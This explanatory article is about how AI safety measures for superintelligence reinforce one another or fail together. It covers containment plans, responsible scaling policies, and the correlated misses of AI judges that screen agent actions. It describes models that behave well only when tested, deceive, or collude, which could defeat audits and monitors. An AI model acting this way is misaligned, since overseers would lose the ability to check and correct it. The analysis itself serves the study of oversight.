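# Coordinated, Mutually Reinforcing Measures for Containing the Risks of Artificial Superintelligence

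## What does it mean to contain superintelligence with measures that reinforce one another?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every kind of intellectual work. People who expect it have proposed many ways of keeping it under control, including off switches, outside audits, limits on the sale of advanced chips, licences and treaties. Some of them also argue that no single measure will be enough, so the measures should be designed to strengthen one another. The best-known wording of this idea comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with the publisher Michael Bhaskar, describes containment as "a virtuous circle of mutually reinforcing measures". A virtuous circle is a feedback loop in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

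A measure here is any technical, commercial, legal or diplomatic step meant to lower the risk. Two measures reinforce each other when they cut risk more together than they would if they worked independently.

Superintelligence poses several risks. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Alignment is the work of preventing this by making a system's aims and conduct match what people want from it. Another risk is misuse, which can happen even when alignment succeeds, because an obedient system can help its user design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Rivalry between states adds the danger of war, since a state that succeeds in building superintelligence may look to its rivals like a threat to their survival. A state that hurries to keep ahead of its rivals may also lose control of its system, which endangers everyone.

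Frontier developers currently make most of the relevant decisions. These are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models among the most capable yet built. Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If that process speeds up, every safeguard that depends on slow human institutions has less time to catch up.

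### Containing a technology and confining a machine

In their glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". This covers a whole technology, wherever anyone builds or uses it. In everyday speech, containing an AI suggests something narrower, such as running it on a computer with no network connection and watching what it does. Suleyman and Bhaskar call this technical containment, which includes air gaps, sandboxes, simulations and off switches, and treat it as one part of a much larger effort. In an interview with Marketplace (2023), Suleyman said that people should always be able to slow a technology down or even stop it.

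The difference matters because perfectly confining one system does nothing about the next system, or about the one a competitor is training. Suleyman and Bhaskar make the same point about alignment, which developers have to achieve again every time somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI. By their test, a technology is contained when people know and manage the ways it can fail, and when the means of governing it "escalate in parallel with its capabilities". Containment therefore depends partly on speed, because a society could improve its safeguards every year and still be losing control if the technology improved faster.

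"Containment" was a Cold War term, as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) noted when Suleyman was pressing for government licences for powerful AI systems. It referred to the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, which the diplomat George Kennan had set out. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) borrows Kennan's idea of a policy that works on every front at once, but without a Soviet-style adversary. He wants a balance of power between humans and their tools. He says containment does not mean putting AI in "a sealed box", although he would seal up rogue AI malware or an engineered pathogen.

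The essay repeats the book's goal of creating "interlinked and mutually reinforcing technical, cultural, legal, and political mechanisms". Suleyman writes that regulation, technical safety, new forms of ownership and new kinds of accountability are all necessary, but that none is sufficient by itself. He argues against relying on regulation alone because legislatures take years to pass a law while the technology changes weekly, and because governments want to own the technology as much as they want to restrain it. Suleyman and Bhaskar also complain that specialists in algorithmic bias, biological risk, drones and automation hold separate conversations and run hundreds of separate programmes, with no overall plan.

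### The ten steps

Suleyman and Bhaskar propose a ten-step plan, which they picture as concentric circles that start close to the code and widen to include all of society.

1. Technical safety. Governments and companies fund safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme, keep dangerous systems physically apart, and work towards a reliable off switch. How to switch off something that is widely distributed and might resist is, the authors concede, an open question.
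2. Audits. Testers attack systems under controlled conditions to find their faults, and outsiders verify what developers claim about safety. Firms that sell access to powerful models check who their customers are, as banks do.
3. Choke points. A handful of firms control certain stages of the supply chain, such as advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing, so a limit applied there can slow the whole field. The United States used one in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced semiconductors to China.
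4. Makers. The people who build the technology put controls into it from the start. Critics should join them, because those who build a system have the practical means to change its course.
5. Businesses. Founders design companies that tie profit to a social purpose, which the authors admit is "incredibly hard" to make work in practice.
6. Governments. States develop expertise of their own, license the most sophisticated systems and tax capital more heavily. American labour bears an average tax rate of 25 per cent, the authors note, against 5 per cent for equipment and software.
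7. Alliances. States make treaties with their adversaries as well as their friends. A new international body, the AI Audit Authority, would begin by monitoring the field and would not itself regulate or build anything.
8. Culture. Companies tell the world promptly when something goes wrong, and researchers stop to think through the consequences before they build or publish. Scientists adopt something like the Hippocratic oath.
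9. Movements. Citizens demand all of this, through campaigns and citizens' assemblies, and hold each of the other parties to account.
10. Coherence. Each element works in harmony with the others, so that the result is not what the authors call a "gap-filled cacophony of competing programs".

A legislature could fund safety research, and a company could adopt a new charter, without anyone else acting. Coherence, however, depends on the other nine steps, because it describes how they affect one another. A country could in principle carry out all nine and still lack it. The book contains a possible example. It describes the American chip controls of 2022 as a declaration of war on China, and a few pages later it says that no path to safety exists without working with one's adversaries. A government that made aggressive use of choke points might find treaties harder to get.

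In other pairs of steps, one helps the other. Technical safety needs audits because, according to a passage from the book that Mitcham and Fuchs quote in their review, safety measures do little good if nobody can verify them. Both take time to build, and choke points provide more of it. Suleyman and Bhaskar say the extra time could be used to test the off switch, build defensive technologies, pass a bill and form alliances. Each of these links runs in only one direction, though. For the measures to reinforce one another, the help would have to run both ways. For example, better audits would have to make a treaty easier to sign, and the treaty would have to open more laboratories to audit.

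It is hard to tell how strong a connection Suleyman and Bhaskar have in mind, because they describe it in several ways that do not mean the same thing. They say the steps are united by marginal gains, "the slow and constant aggregation of small efforts", which is a sum in which each step contributes its share whether or not the others happen. They also speak of layers of an onion and of a "hard, nested set of constraints", which is closer to defence in depth, the use of several safeguards in sequence so that harm requires all of them to fail. Those safeguards need not strengthen one another, just as a second lock on a door does not make the first any stronger. The virtuous circle is a more ambitious idea, in which the steps do reinforce one another. Their order and fit then matter, and a missing step weakens the ones already in place. If the steps simply add up, a government can begin anywhere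 and loses only the contribution of any step it leaves out.

This bears on the most common complaint about the plan, that nobody could carry it out. Worley, in a review of *The Coming Wave* for the US Air Force's Air University, calls most of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost, though he accepts them as a starting point for discussion. Suppose containment needed all nine substantive steps, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance of getting all nine would be 0.8 to the ninth power, or about 13 per cent. The virtuous circle depends on the chances not being independent, so that success with one step raises the odds of the next. If the steps don't reinforce one another in this way, each additional step the plan requires makes it less likely to succeed.

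Suleyman and Bhaskar believe that containment is "not possible in our current world", but hope their ten steps will change the underlying conditions enough to give it a chance. They do not expect to finish this work, and compare contained technology to liberal democracy, an equilibrium that people have to keep defending. They also warn that the pursuit of control can itself end in a surveillance state.

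Calls for this kind of joint effort predate the book. In 2018 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, held a strategy meeting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, and relations between the great powers. The white paper that followed, *Artificial General Intelligence* by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, named ethics, technical alignment, cybersecurity and human coordination as areas with hard problems, and argued that early progress on coordination would allow more time for work on the other three. It recommended starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to set precedents for harder negotiations later.

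### Suleyman's position since the book

*The Coming Wave* covers synthetic biology as well as AI, and superintelligence is not its main subject. It argues that technologists had become too absorbed in the prospect of an AI that improves itself without limit, and focuses instead on "artificial capable intelligence", meaning systems that can carry out complex goals with little oversight. While promoting the book, Suleyman said that AI pursuing its own agenda would become a legitimate concern in perhaps eight to twelve years. Applying his scheme to superintelligence therefore stretches it somewhat, although he has since done so himself.

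Suleyman joined Microsoft in early 2024 and announced its MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025. Until then, Fortune (2025) reported, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and had capped the size of the models it could train, measured in computing power. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. The cap was a commercial term that wasn't designed for safety, but a ceiling on training compute is also a standard proposal for slowing AI down, and Microsoft welcomed the removal of this one. Suleyman and Bhaskar had written that "advantage and control point in opposing directions" when they described this problem for governments two years earlier.

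The team's stated aim is "humanist superintelligence", very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that such systems are meant to be subordinate and controllable, not unbounded. A month later Suleyman went further, promising in an interview covered in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us". He said this seemed to be a novel position in the industry. At the company's Build conference in 2026, he repeated that AI must put humanity first while announcing seven new models, including, TechRadar reported, Microsoft's first reasoning model.

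These commitments all belong to the inner circles of the 2023 scheme, where a single company can act without anyone else's agreement. A promise to stop is worth having, but the announcements, as the press reported them, give outsiders no way to check whether Microsoft has kept it and give competitors no reason to make the same promise. By Suleyman's own argument, the company's commitments would amount to containment only with audits, licences and comparable limits on its rivals.

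### Who would have to act

Different groups hold those missing pieces. Developers control how they train, test and release their systems, and know the most about them. Outside researchers and evaluators can find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publicise, if someone gives them access. Governments can make voluntary practices legally binding and apply limits at choke points that no company controls. Rival states, above all the United States and China, decide whether a limit in one country leads the other to show restraint or lets it pull ahead. The public, which has its own step in the book, acts mostly by putting pressure on these four groups. A government may belong to two of the groups, as a regulator at home and a rival abroad, and may want different things in each role.

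## How can one safety measure make another work better?

A safety measure can supply information that another measure needs, or give it more time. It can also make a promise checkable, change a company's or government's incentives, or build the capacity to enforce a rule. Most proposed links between AI safeguards work in one of these five ways.

### Five routes

Tests run before a model's release cover anticipated failures in controlled settings, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), so they can miss failures nobody thought of. Incident reports after release reveal failures the tests missed, and developers can add these to the tests for their next model. This works only if people can compare the reports, and at present organisations define, sort and report AI incidents inconsistently. People also have to be willing to report. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal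 by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis to copy aviation, which separates incident reporting from liability and leaves investigation to independent bodies. Without that separation, the paper argues, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

Security against theft can buy time for alignment research. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, made this argument in 2023 in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has much of what it takes to run the model. Karnofsky thinks good security could make such a theft take months. He also thinks only months may separate AI that roughly matches people from AI that far exceeds them, so even a short delay could matter a lot. A careful developer could use that time to have its own AI systems work on alignment.

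Whistleblowing can help outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises. If a company promises to test every model before release, its employees can see whether it does, but outsiders cannot. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. It concludes that a programme for AI would work better if it paid rewards, protected whistleblowers, let them report anonymously, gave them advice and had enough staff and money. Everyone in the sample spoke up, so the cases are weaker evidence of what keeps other employees silent than of what motivates whistleblowers.

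A public commitment can change incentives inside the company that makes it. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter safeguards once a model's abilities passed set thresholds. One safeguard was strong resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky, who advised on the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that researchers prioritized classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because of pressure from the policy. The work also required help from many departments, with engineers building the classifiers into products and other staff dealing with customers who complained or wanted exemptions. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something very like the policy, though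 he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Voluntary standards can build the capacity to enforce later laws. A legal requirement for audits achieves little if nobody knows how to audit an AI model. In Karnofsky's playbook, companies first adopt a standard voluntarily, which creates work for people who design tests and carry out audits. When a government later decides to regulate, it hires those people and copies their methods. Something like this may have begun. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) noted that several companies had voluntarily written frameworks for managing catastrophic risks before California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's codes of practice started to require developers to publish such frameworks.

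### A test for reinforcement

A plausible story about one of these routes does not establish how large the effect is. Maor and Howlett, who study the design of public policy, observe that people often use the term "synergy" to justify the number of policy instruments they choose. A stricter definition helps. Let R be the risk of catastrophe with no measure in place, R(A) the risk with measure A alone, R(B) the risk with B alone, and R(A and B) the risk with both. A and B reinforce each other if

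R(A and B)/R < (R(A)/R) × (R(B)/R)

Each fraction is the share of the original risk that remains. If A and B work independently, B removes the same proportion of the risk whether or not A has already removed some, so the shares multiply. A and B reinforce each other if together they leave less risk than the product of their shares.

In an invented example, the baseline risk is 20 per cent. A developer's promise to stop at a danger threshold would lower it to 18 per cent, and so would outside testing. Each measure alone leaves 90 per cent of the risk, so if their effects were independent, the two together would lower it to 20 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 16.2 per cent. If they lower it to 10 per cent instead, they reinforce each other strongly. This might happen because nobody knows without tests when the developer has reached the threshold, and a developer that hasn't promised to stop can carry on even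 after testers report that it has.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that two measures each halve the risk and together cut it from 20 to 5 per cent. This is a better result than the promise and the tests achieved, but the measures don't reinforce each other, because each still only halves the risk, as it would alone. This is called layering, and how far we can trust the multiplication depends on whether the layers fail independently. Two measures can therefore be well worth having without reinforcing each other, and if both are weak, the world can remain in considerable danger even when they do.

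Pharmacologists use the same test for combinations of drugs and call its baseline Bliss independence. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs that each hold a tumour to 40 per cent of its normal growth. If the drugs act independently, the pair should hold it to 16 per cent, and anything lower counts as synergy. Other fields add the separate effects instead of multiplying. In *Designing an Effective Climate-Policy Mix* (2021), van den Bergh, Castro and colleagues define zero synergy as a combined effect equal to the sum of the separate effects. For the promise and the tests, the choice hardly matters, because adding predicts a risk of 16 per cent and multiplying predicts 16.2. For the two measures that each halve the risk, adding predicts no risk, so the actual 5 per cent would count as negative synergy. Multiplying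 suits catastrophes better, because one measure can't prevent a catastrophe that the other has already prevented.

A pair of measures can pass the test without being the best use of a budget. *Analysis of drug combinations* describes two simulated drugs, each of which has 25 per cent of the full effect at four units and 91 per cent at eight. A mixture of four units of each would count as synergistic by the Bliss standard if its effect exceeded about 44 per cent, but a mixture just above that threshold would be far less effective than eight units of either drug alone. Similarly, audits and whistleblower rewards might reinforce each other, yet a government might still gain more by spending all the money on audits.

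A promise can make tests more useful when outsiders run them, but less reliable when the company that made the promise runs them itself. Under Anthropic's original policy, crossing a higher threshold could have obliged the company to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that its models had crossed one. Karnofsky says he felt that pressure, though he does not think it led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

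### Complementary measures

Economists have a general theory of things that work better together. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, used it to explain why firms elsewhere had often failed when they copied single features of Japanese business. They call a group of activities complements if doing more of some of them raises the return to doing more of the others. For two measures and a benefit f, the condition is

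f(A) − f(neither) ≤ f(A and B) − f(B)

The left side is the gain from adding A to nothing, and the right side is the gain from adding A to B. Economists call a function with this property supermodular. If f is minus the logarithm of the risk, the strict form of this inequality is the same as the test above, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

Rearranging the inequality swaps A and B without changing its meaning, so complementarity is always mutual. For example, outside testing makes a promise credible, and the promise makes the tests more valuable because somebody will now act on the results, even though the tests themselves are no better. The one-way links in Suleyman and Bhaskar's plan, such as the time that choke points provide for technical safety, can therefore satisfy the inequality. Satisfying it does not make them a virtuous circle, because complementarity alone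 does not guarantee that anybody will take the next step.

Milgrom and Roberts show that a complete set of changes can be an improvement even when each change would do harm by itself. Reformers can seldom change everything at once, so they may see results get worse and give up halfway. For example, a government could require AI developers to get licenses before it had trained any inspectors. The industry would bear the cost, nobody would be any safer, and the legislature might repeal the law before the inspectors were ready.

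Checking a large plan for complementarity is laborious. Milgrom and Roberts prove that it is enough to check the measures two at a time while holding the rest fixed, but each pair must be complementary under every setting of the rest. The nine substantive steps in Suleyman and Bhaskar's plan form 36 pairs. If each of the other seven steps is either in place or missing, each pair must be checked under 128 settings, which makes 4,608 comparisons. Studies of real organisations have tended to examine much less. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of that literature, urges researchers to study many elements together because a few selected ones represent an organisation poorly.

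In climate policy, the form of one measure can determine whether a second adds to its effect. Suppose a government caps total emissions, lets firms trade permits, and also requires power companies to use more renewable energy. The power companies need fewer permits, so the price of a permit falls, and other firms buy the spare ones and emit more. Total emissions stay at the cap. Van den Bergh and colleagues cite an assessment of a European case in which the extra requirement cut the permit price from €41 to €16 per tonne and raised the cost of meeting the target by more than 60 per cent. If the government taxes carbon instead, the same requirement can have its full effect, because the tax does not fall when emissions do. This holds only if the requirement targets reductions too expensive for the tax to bring about.

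A tradable cap on the computing power used to train AI would have the same weakness as a carbon market, since one developer's restraint would free up permits for another. The European Union has partly fixed this in its carbon market with a reserve that automatically withdraws permits when other policies reduce demand for them, as Scott and Stechemesser explain in *Policy mixes outperform standalone measures in advancing emissions reductions*.

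### How a virtuous circle multiplies gains and losses

Complementary measures can also set off a chain of responses. Milgrom and Roberts describe how an increase in one activity raises the return to others. As those activities grow, they raise the return to the first, so the final change is larger than the initial one. Trust between AI developers and governments could grow this way. For example, a developer might open its laboratory to inspectors, a government might respond by sharing intelligence about attempts to steal the developer's models, and the developer might then give the inspectors more access.

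Suppose each gain in trust brings a further gain g times as large, where g is less than 1. If the first gain is one unit, the total gain, T, is 1 + g + g² + g³ and so on. Everything after the first unit is g times the whole series, so T = 1 + gT, which gives T = 1/(1 − g). The total is twice the first gain when g is 0.5 and five times the first gain when g is 0.8. If g were 1 or more, trust would keep growing until something outside the formula stopped it, such as the parties having no more secrets to share.

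The same formula applies to losses. When g is 0.8, a broken promise that directly destroys one unit of trust ends up destroying five. Strengthening the links between measures enough to raise g from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the total effect of each success or betrayal two and a half times as large. Nobody has measured g for AI safety, and it may differ for gains and losses. If people lose trust faster than they build it, a tightly linked set of measures could do worse than a loosely linked one.

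Anthropic's revision of its policy in February 2026 started an argument about a loss of this kind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous, and treated this as a matter of trust. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, replied to such criticism that the company should never have seemed to promise a unilateral pause. He thought dropping the commitment at the last possible moment would have sent other developers a much worse signal. Both men assume that one company's broken promise affects what others believe about promises in general.

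### Karnofsky's playbook

Karnofsky calls his proposals a playbook rather than a plan because, to him, "plan" suggests that the world will almost certainly fail unless several difficult things all happen. He thinks there is a fair chance of avoiding disaster even with little more effort than people were making in 2023. To improve the odds, he recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. He chose these measures so that any success with one would help, and more success would help more, even if people badly neglected the others. Because each measure helps on its own, his approach avoids the objection that a plan becomes less likely to succeed with every step it requires, but measures chosen this way need not reinforce one another.

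Yet the playbook contains several links of the kind the test is meant to detect. A single convincing demonstration of a model that behaves well only while it lacks an opportunity to misbehave could greatly strengthen the case for standards. If standards kept companies from releasing models they could not show to be safe, anyone who found a good approach to alignment would stand to make a lot of money. A careful company could pay for alignment research and develop practices for others to copy. Security depends most on these links. Karnofsky doubts that even great success with security would be enough if everything else went badly, except in one scenario he calls somewhat far-fetched.

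He hopes that all this will lead "safe actors" to team up until they outnumber the unsafe ones and can slow or stop them. This suggests another way measures can reinforce each other, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose cautious developers control 40 per cent of the computing power at the frontier. Cheaper alignment methods would win over developers with another 8 per cent, and so would an industry standard. Either measure alone leaves the cautious side in a minority at 48 per cent and lowers the risk only from 20 to 18 per cent. Both together give it a majority of 56 per cent and lower the risk to 10 per cent. The two measures pass the test even though neither improves the other. Milgrom and Roberts give the general rule that measures adding to the same total are complements if the benefit grows at an increasing rate as the total rises. Once the cautious side had a secure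 majority, further gains would probably matter less, and the same two measures could become partial substitutes.

The argument rests on two assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. One is that the outcome depends on how many systems are safe and how many are dangerous. If attack is much easier than defence, a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe even if safe systems greatly outnumber it. Karnofsky accepts that this is plausible but does not think it should be the default expectation.

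The other assumption is that enough developers can be persuaded to take part. In the playbook, Karnofsky imagined that once several leading companies had adopted a standard, holdouts would find it harder to attract talent and customers. He also admitted that standards might slow only cautious developers and let others overtake them. Two years later, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he rejected the idea that all developers wish they could slow down together. He said too many of them do not believe in the risks or do not care, and that if Anthropic slowed down, these developers would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit people who want to work at the frontier.

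These views are compatible if rivals' willingness to copy a safeguard depends on how much it burdens them. They may copy a filter that is little burden but refuse to match a delay that would lose them the lead. Teaming up would then spread the less burdensome safeguards but stall at the more burdensome ones, whose adoption would depend mainly on the payoffs between rivals. Karnofsky seems to accept this limit, since he sees no way to reach a really low level of risk without government policy. He has a personal stake in the industry, since his wife is the president of Anthropic, and he disclosed in the playbook that she owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

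### What researchers have measured

The playbook rests on argument rather than measurement, as do most claims that AI safety measures reinforce one another. Nobody can apply the test directly to superintelligence, because the baseline risk is a matter of judgement. Other fields have produced some measurements, but few are full tests.

The clearest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants paid the auditors who checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment that changed the market for audits to give auditors a reason to be accurate. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. With the new incentives, they reported more truthfully, and the plants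 then cut their pollution. The legal limit was the same throughout, so the experiment is good evidence that honest checking makes an existing rule work better. A full test of whether the two measures reinforce each other would also need plants with honest auditors and no legal limit, which the experiment did not include.

Larger studies cover more policies but with less certainty. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues searched for sudden large falls in emissions across 41 countries and for policies that might explain them. Out of about 1,500 policies, they identified 63 successful interventions. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs of fossil-fuel heating coincided with an average fall in emissions of about 32 per cent when combined with other policies, and about 13 per cent when used alone. Taxation was the exception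 and did about as well or better alone.

The gap between 32 and 13 per cent may not be reinforcement. A ban alone left 87 per cent of emissions and the mix left 68 per cent, so the mix passes the multiplicative test only if its other policies alone would have cut emissions by less than about 22 per cent. The study does not give that figure, but the average fall across all the successes in buildings was 22.7 per cent. Stechemesser and colleagues say they cannot rule out that one policy in a mix caused most of the fall, or that another weakened it. Their method also detects only large falls, so the averages leave out mixes that achieved little.

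Evidence about AI itself comes mostly from companies describing their own experience. In its 2026 review, Anthropic reported that its policy had some of the effects it hoped for but not others. The policy pushed the company to build stronger safeguards, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. This is consistent with measures reinforcing each other through incentives and capacity, although nobody knows what the other companies and legislators would have done if Anthropic had published nothing.

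Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. This largely failed because the evidence was unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

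## When do several layers of protection fail together?

People who can't find one reliable safeguard usually layer several unreliable ones. Nuclear engineers have worked out this approach, called defence in depth, in detail. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels. The first is careful design and construction, to prevent abnormal operation. The second is control systems that catch the faults that occur anyway, and the third is special safety systems that take over if the controls fail. If those fail too, operators at the fourth level try to keep the accident from getting worse. The fifth is the emergency response outside the plant. The group called the independence of the levels "a key element", because a failure at one level must not spread to the next.

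In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compares each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident can happen when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason traces the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions result from the decisions of designers and managers, and can go unnoticed for years. They include understaffing, time pressure and badly designed equipment, any of which could weaken several slices at once.

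### The arithmetic of a shared failure

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the case for layers rests on multiplying their probabilities of failure. Four independent layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of some condition that defeats all four. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, the failure of several safeguards at once for the same underlying reason. To keep each layer's overall failure rate at 10 per cent, its failure rate in the absence of the condition, q, must satisfy

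0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

which makes q about 5.3 per cent. The chance that all four layers fail is then

0.05 + 0.95q⁴ ≈ 0.050007

or about 5 per cent, some 500 times higher than before. Anyone who tested the layers one at a time would find the same 10 per cent failure rate in both cases.

If the layers were independent, adding a fifth would make joint failure ten times less likely. If the fifth layer is exposed to the same condition as the others, it lowers the probability of joint failure only from 5.0007 to 5.00004 per cent. A fifth layer that also failed 10 per cent of the time but wasn't affected by the condition would lower it to about 0.5 per cent. Even a layer that failed half the time would halve the risk if its failures were independent of the others'.

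In a power station, the 5 per cent might mean that one emergency in twenty involves a flood. With superintelligence, it more often measures doubt about a fact, such as whether very capable models will hide their aims. If they do, the layers may fail every time, and a long record of success with models that hid nothing would have given little warning.

The Fukushima accident is an example of common-cause failure. Nuclear designers often follow the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working when any one component fails. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the engineered systems at Fukushima performed remarkably well, but the criterion was inadequate because the tsunami was an overwhelming common cause. The IAEA group had warned 15 years earlier that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

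### What AI safeguards could have in common

A model that behaves well only during tests could defeat many safeguards at once. The developer's own tests would find nothing wrong, and neither would outside auditors who ran similar tests. A promise to stop at a danger threshold would never take effect, because no test would show that the model had reached it. A law that relied on those audits would fail too. Linking tests and promises lets them reinforce each other, but it also means that one can fail because the other does. Security against theft and limits on chip sales don't depend on the tests in this way.

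Commercial pressure could weaken all of a company's safeguards, as Reason's latent conditions do. The people who test a model, protect its weights and monitor its use may work in separate teams, but they share a budget and a launch date. A decision to release early could shorten the tests, postpone the security work and leave fewer people to read the alerts. Outside checks help only if the people who carry them out are free from the same pressure. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were not free from it while the plants they inspected paid them.

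Safeguards may also share blind spots because they run on the same or similar AI models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One safeguard used 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were AI models that judged each action.

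Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 per cent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 per cent. The rules alone missed more than either judge, at 13.4 per cent. Yet the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

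Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g

where P is the rate at which all the layers miss together and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges were worth about 1.3 layers. So were the four invented layers above, once they shared a 5 per cent chance of failure. Yang found no clear advantage in using judges from different companies. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but caught no additional action that three AI judges had let through. A safeguard's score in isolation can therefore be a poor guide to what it adds.

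These results do not show that fixed rules work well in general. The rules missed 53 per cent of actions of a kind they were not written for. In a separate collection from another team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the rules and the judges failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There was also too little data to establish that any pair of safeguards failed independently.

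Software engineers have studied the same problem since the 1980s. In a well-known 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI models from several companies in three programming languages. In a million tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even though different models had written them in different languages.

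Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made, but left those that many programs shared.

More capable models may share more blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence from many pairs of models that errors become more correlated as capability rises, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If this trend continues, safeguards built from AI models would share the most blind spots when people relied on them most.

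### Which alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far alignment techniques are prone to failing together. They draw on existing research to assess whether each of seven techniques is vulnerable to each of seven conditions that might cause failure.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. A variant uses ratings from another AI. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the internal patterns behind a behaviour. The last two are more radical. Scientist AI would be a system without goals of its own, and iterated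 amplification trains a system on hard tasks that people have broken into easier ones.

The first condition is that developers won't accept the technique's expense or the loss of performance it causes, together called its "safety tax". Other conditions are very high capability, a sudden jump in capability, deception that emerges early in training, and collusion between AI systems. Another is emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. A technique may also fail if checking an answer is no easier than producing it, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable.

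| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
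| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback is vulnerable to five conditions, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to all five as well. Adding either of them to human feedback therefore removes none of its vulnerabilities, at least when each is scored only as present or absent. For example, a large jump in capability can produce answers that people don't understand and so can't reliably rate, and it may leave an AI supervisor from one generation too weak to judge the next. Debate might fail similarly, since its human judge has to follow the argument.

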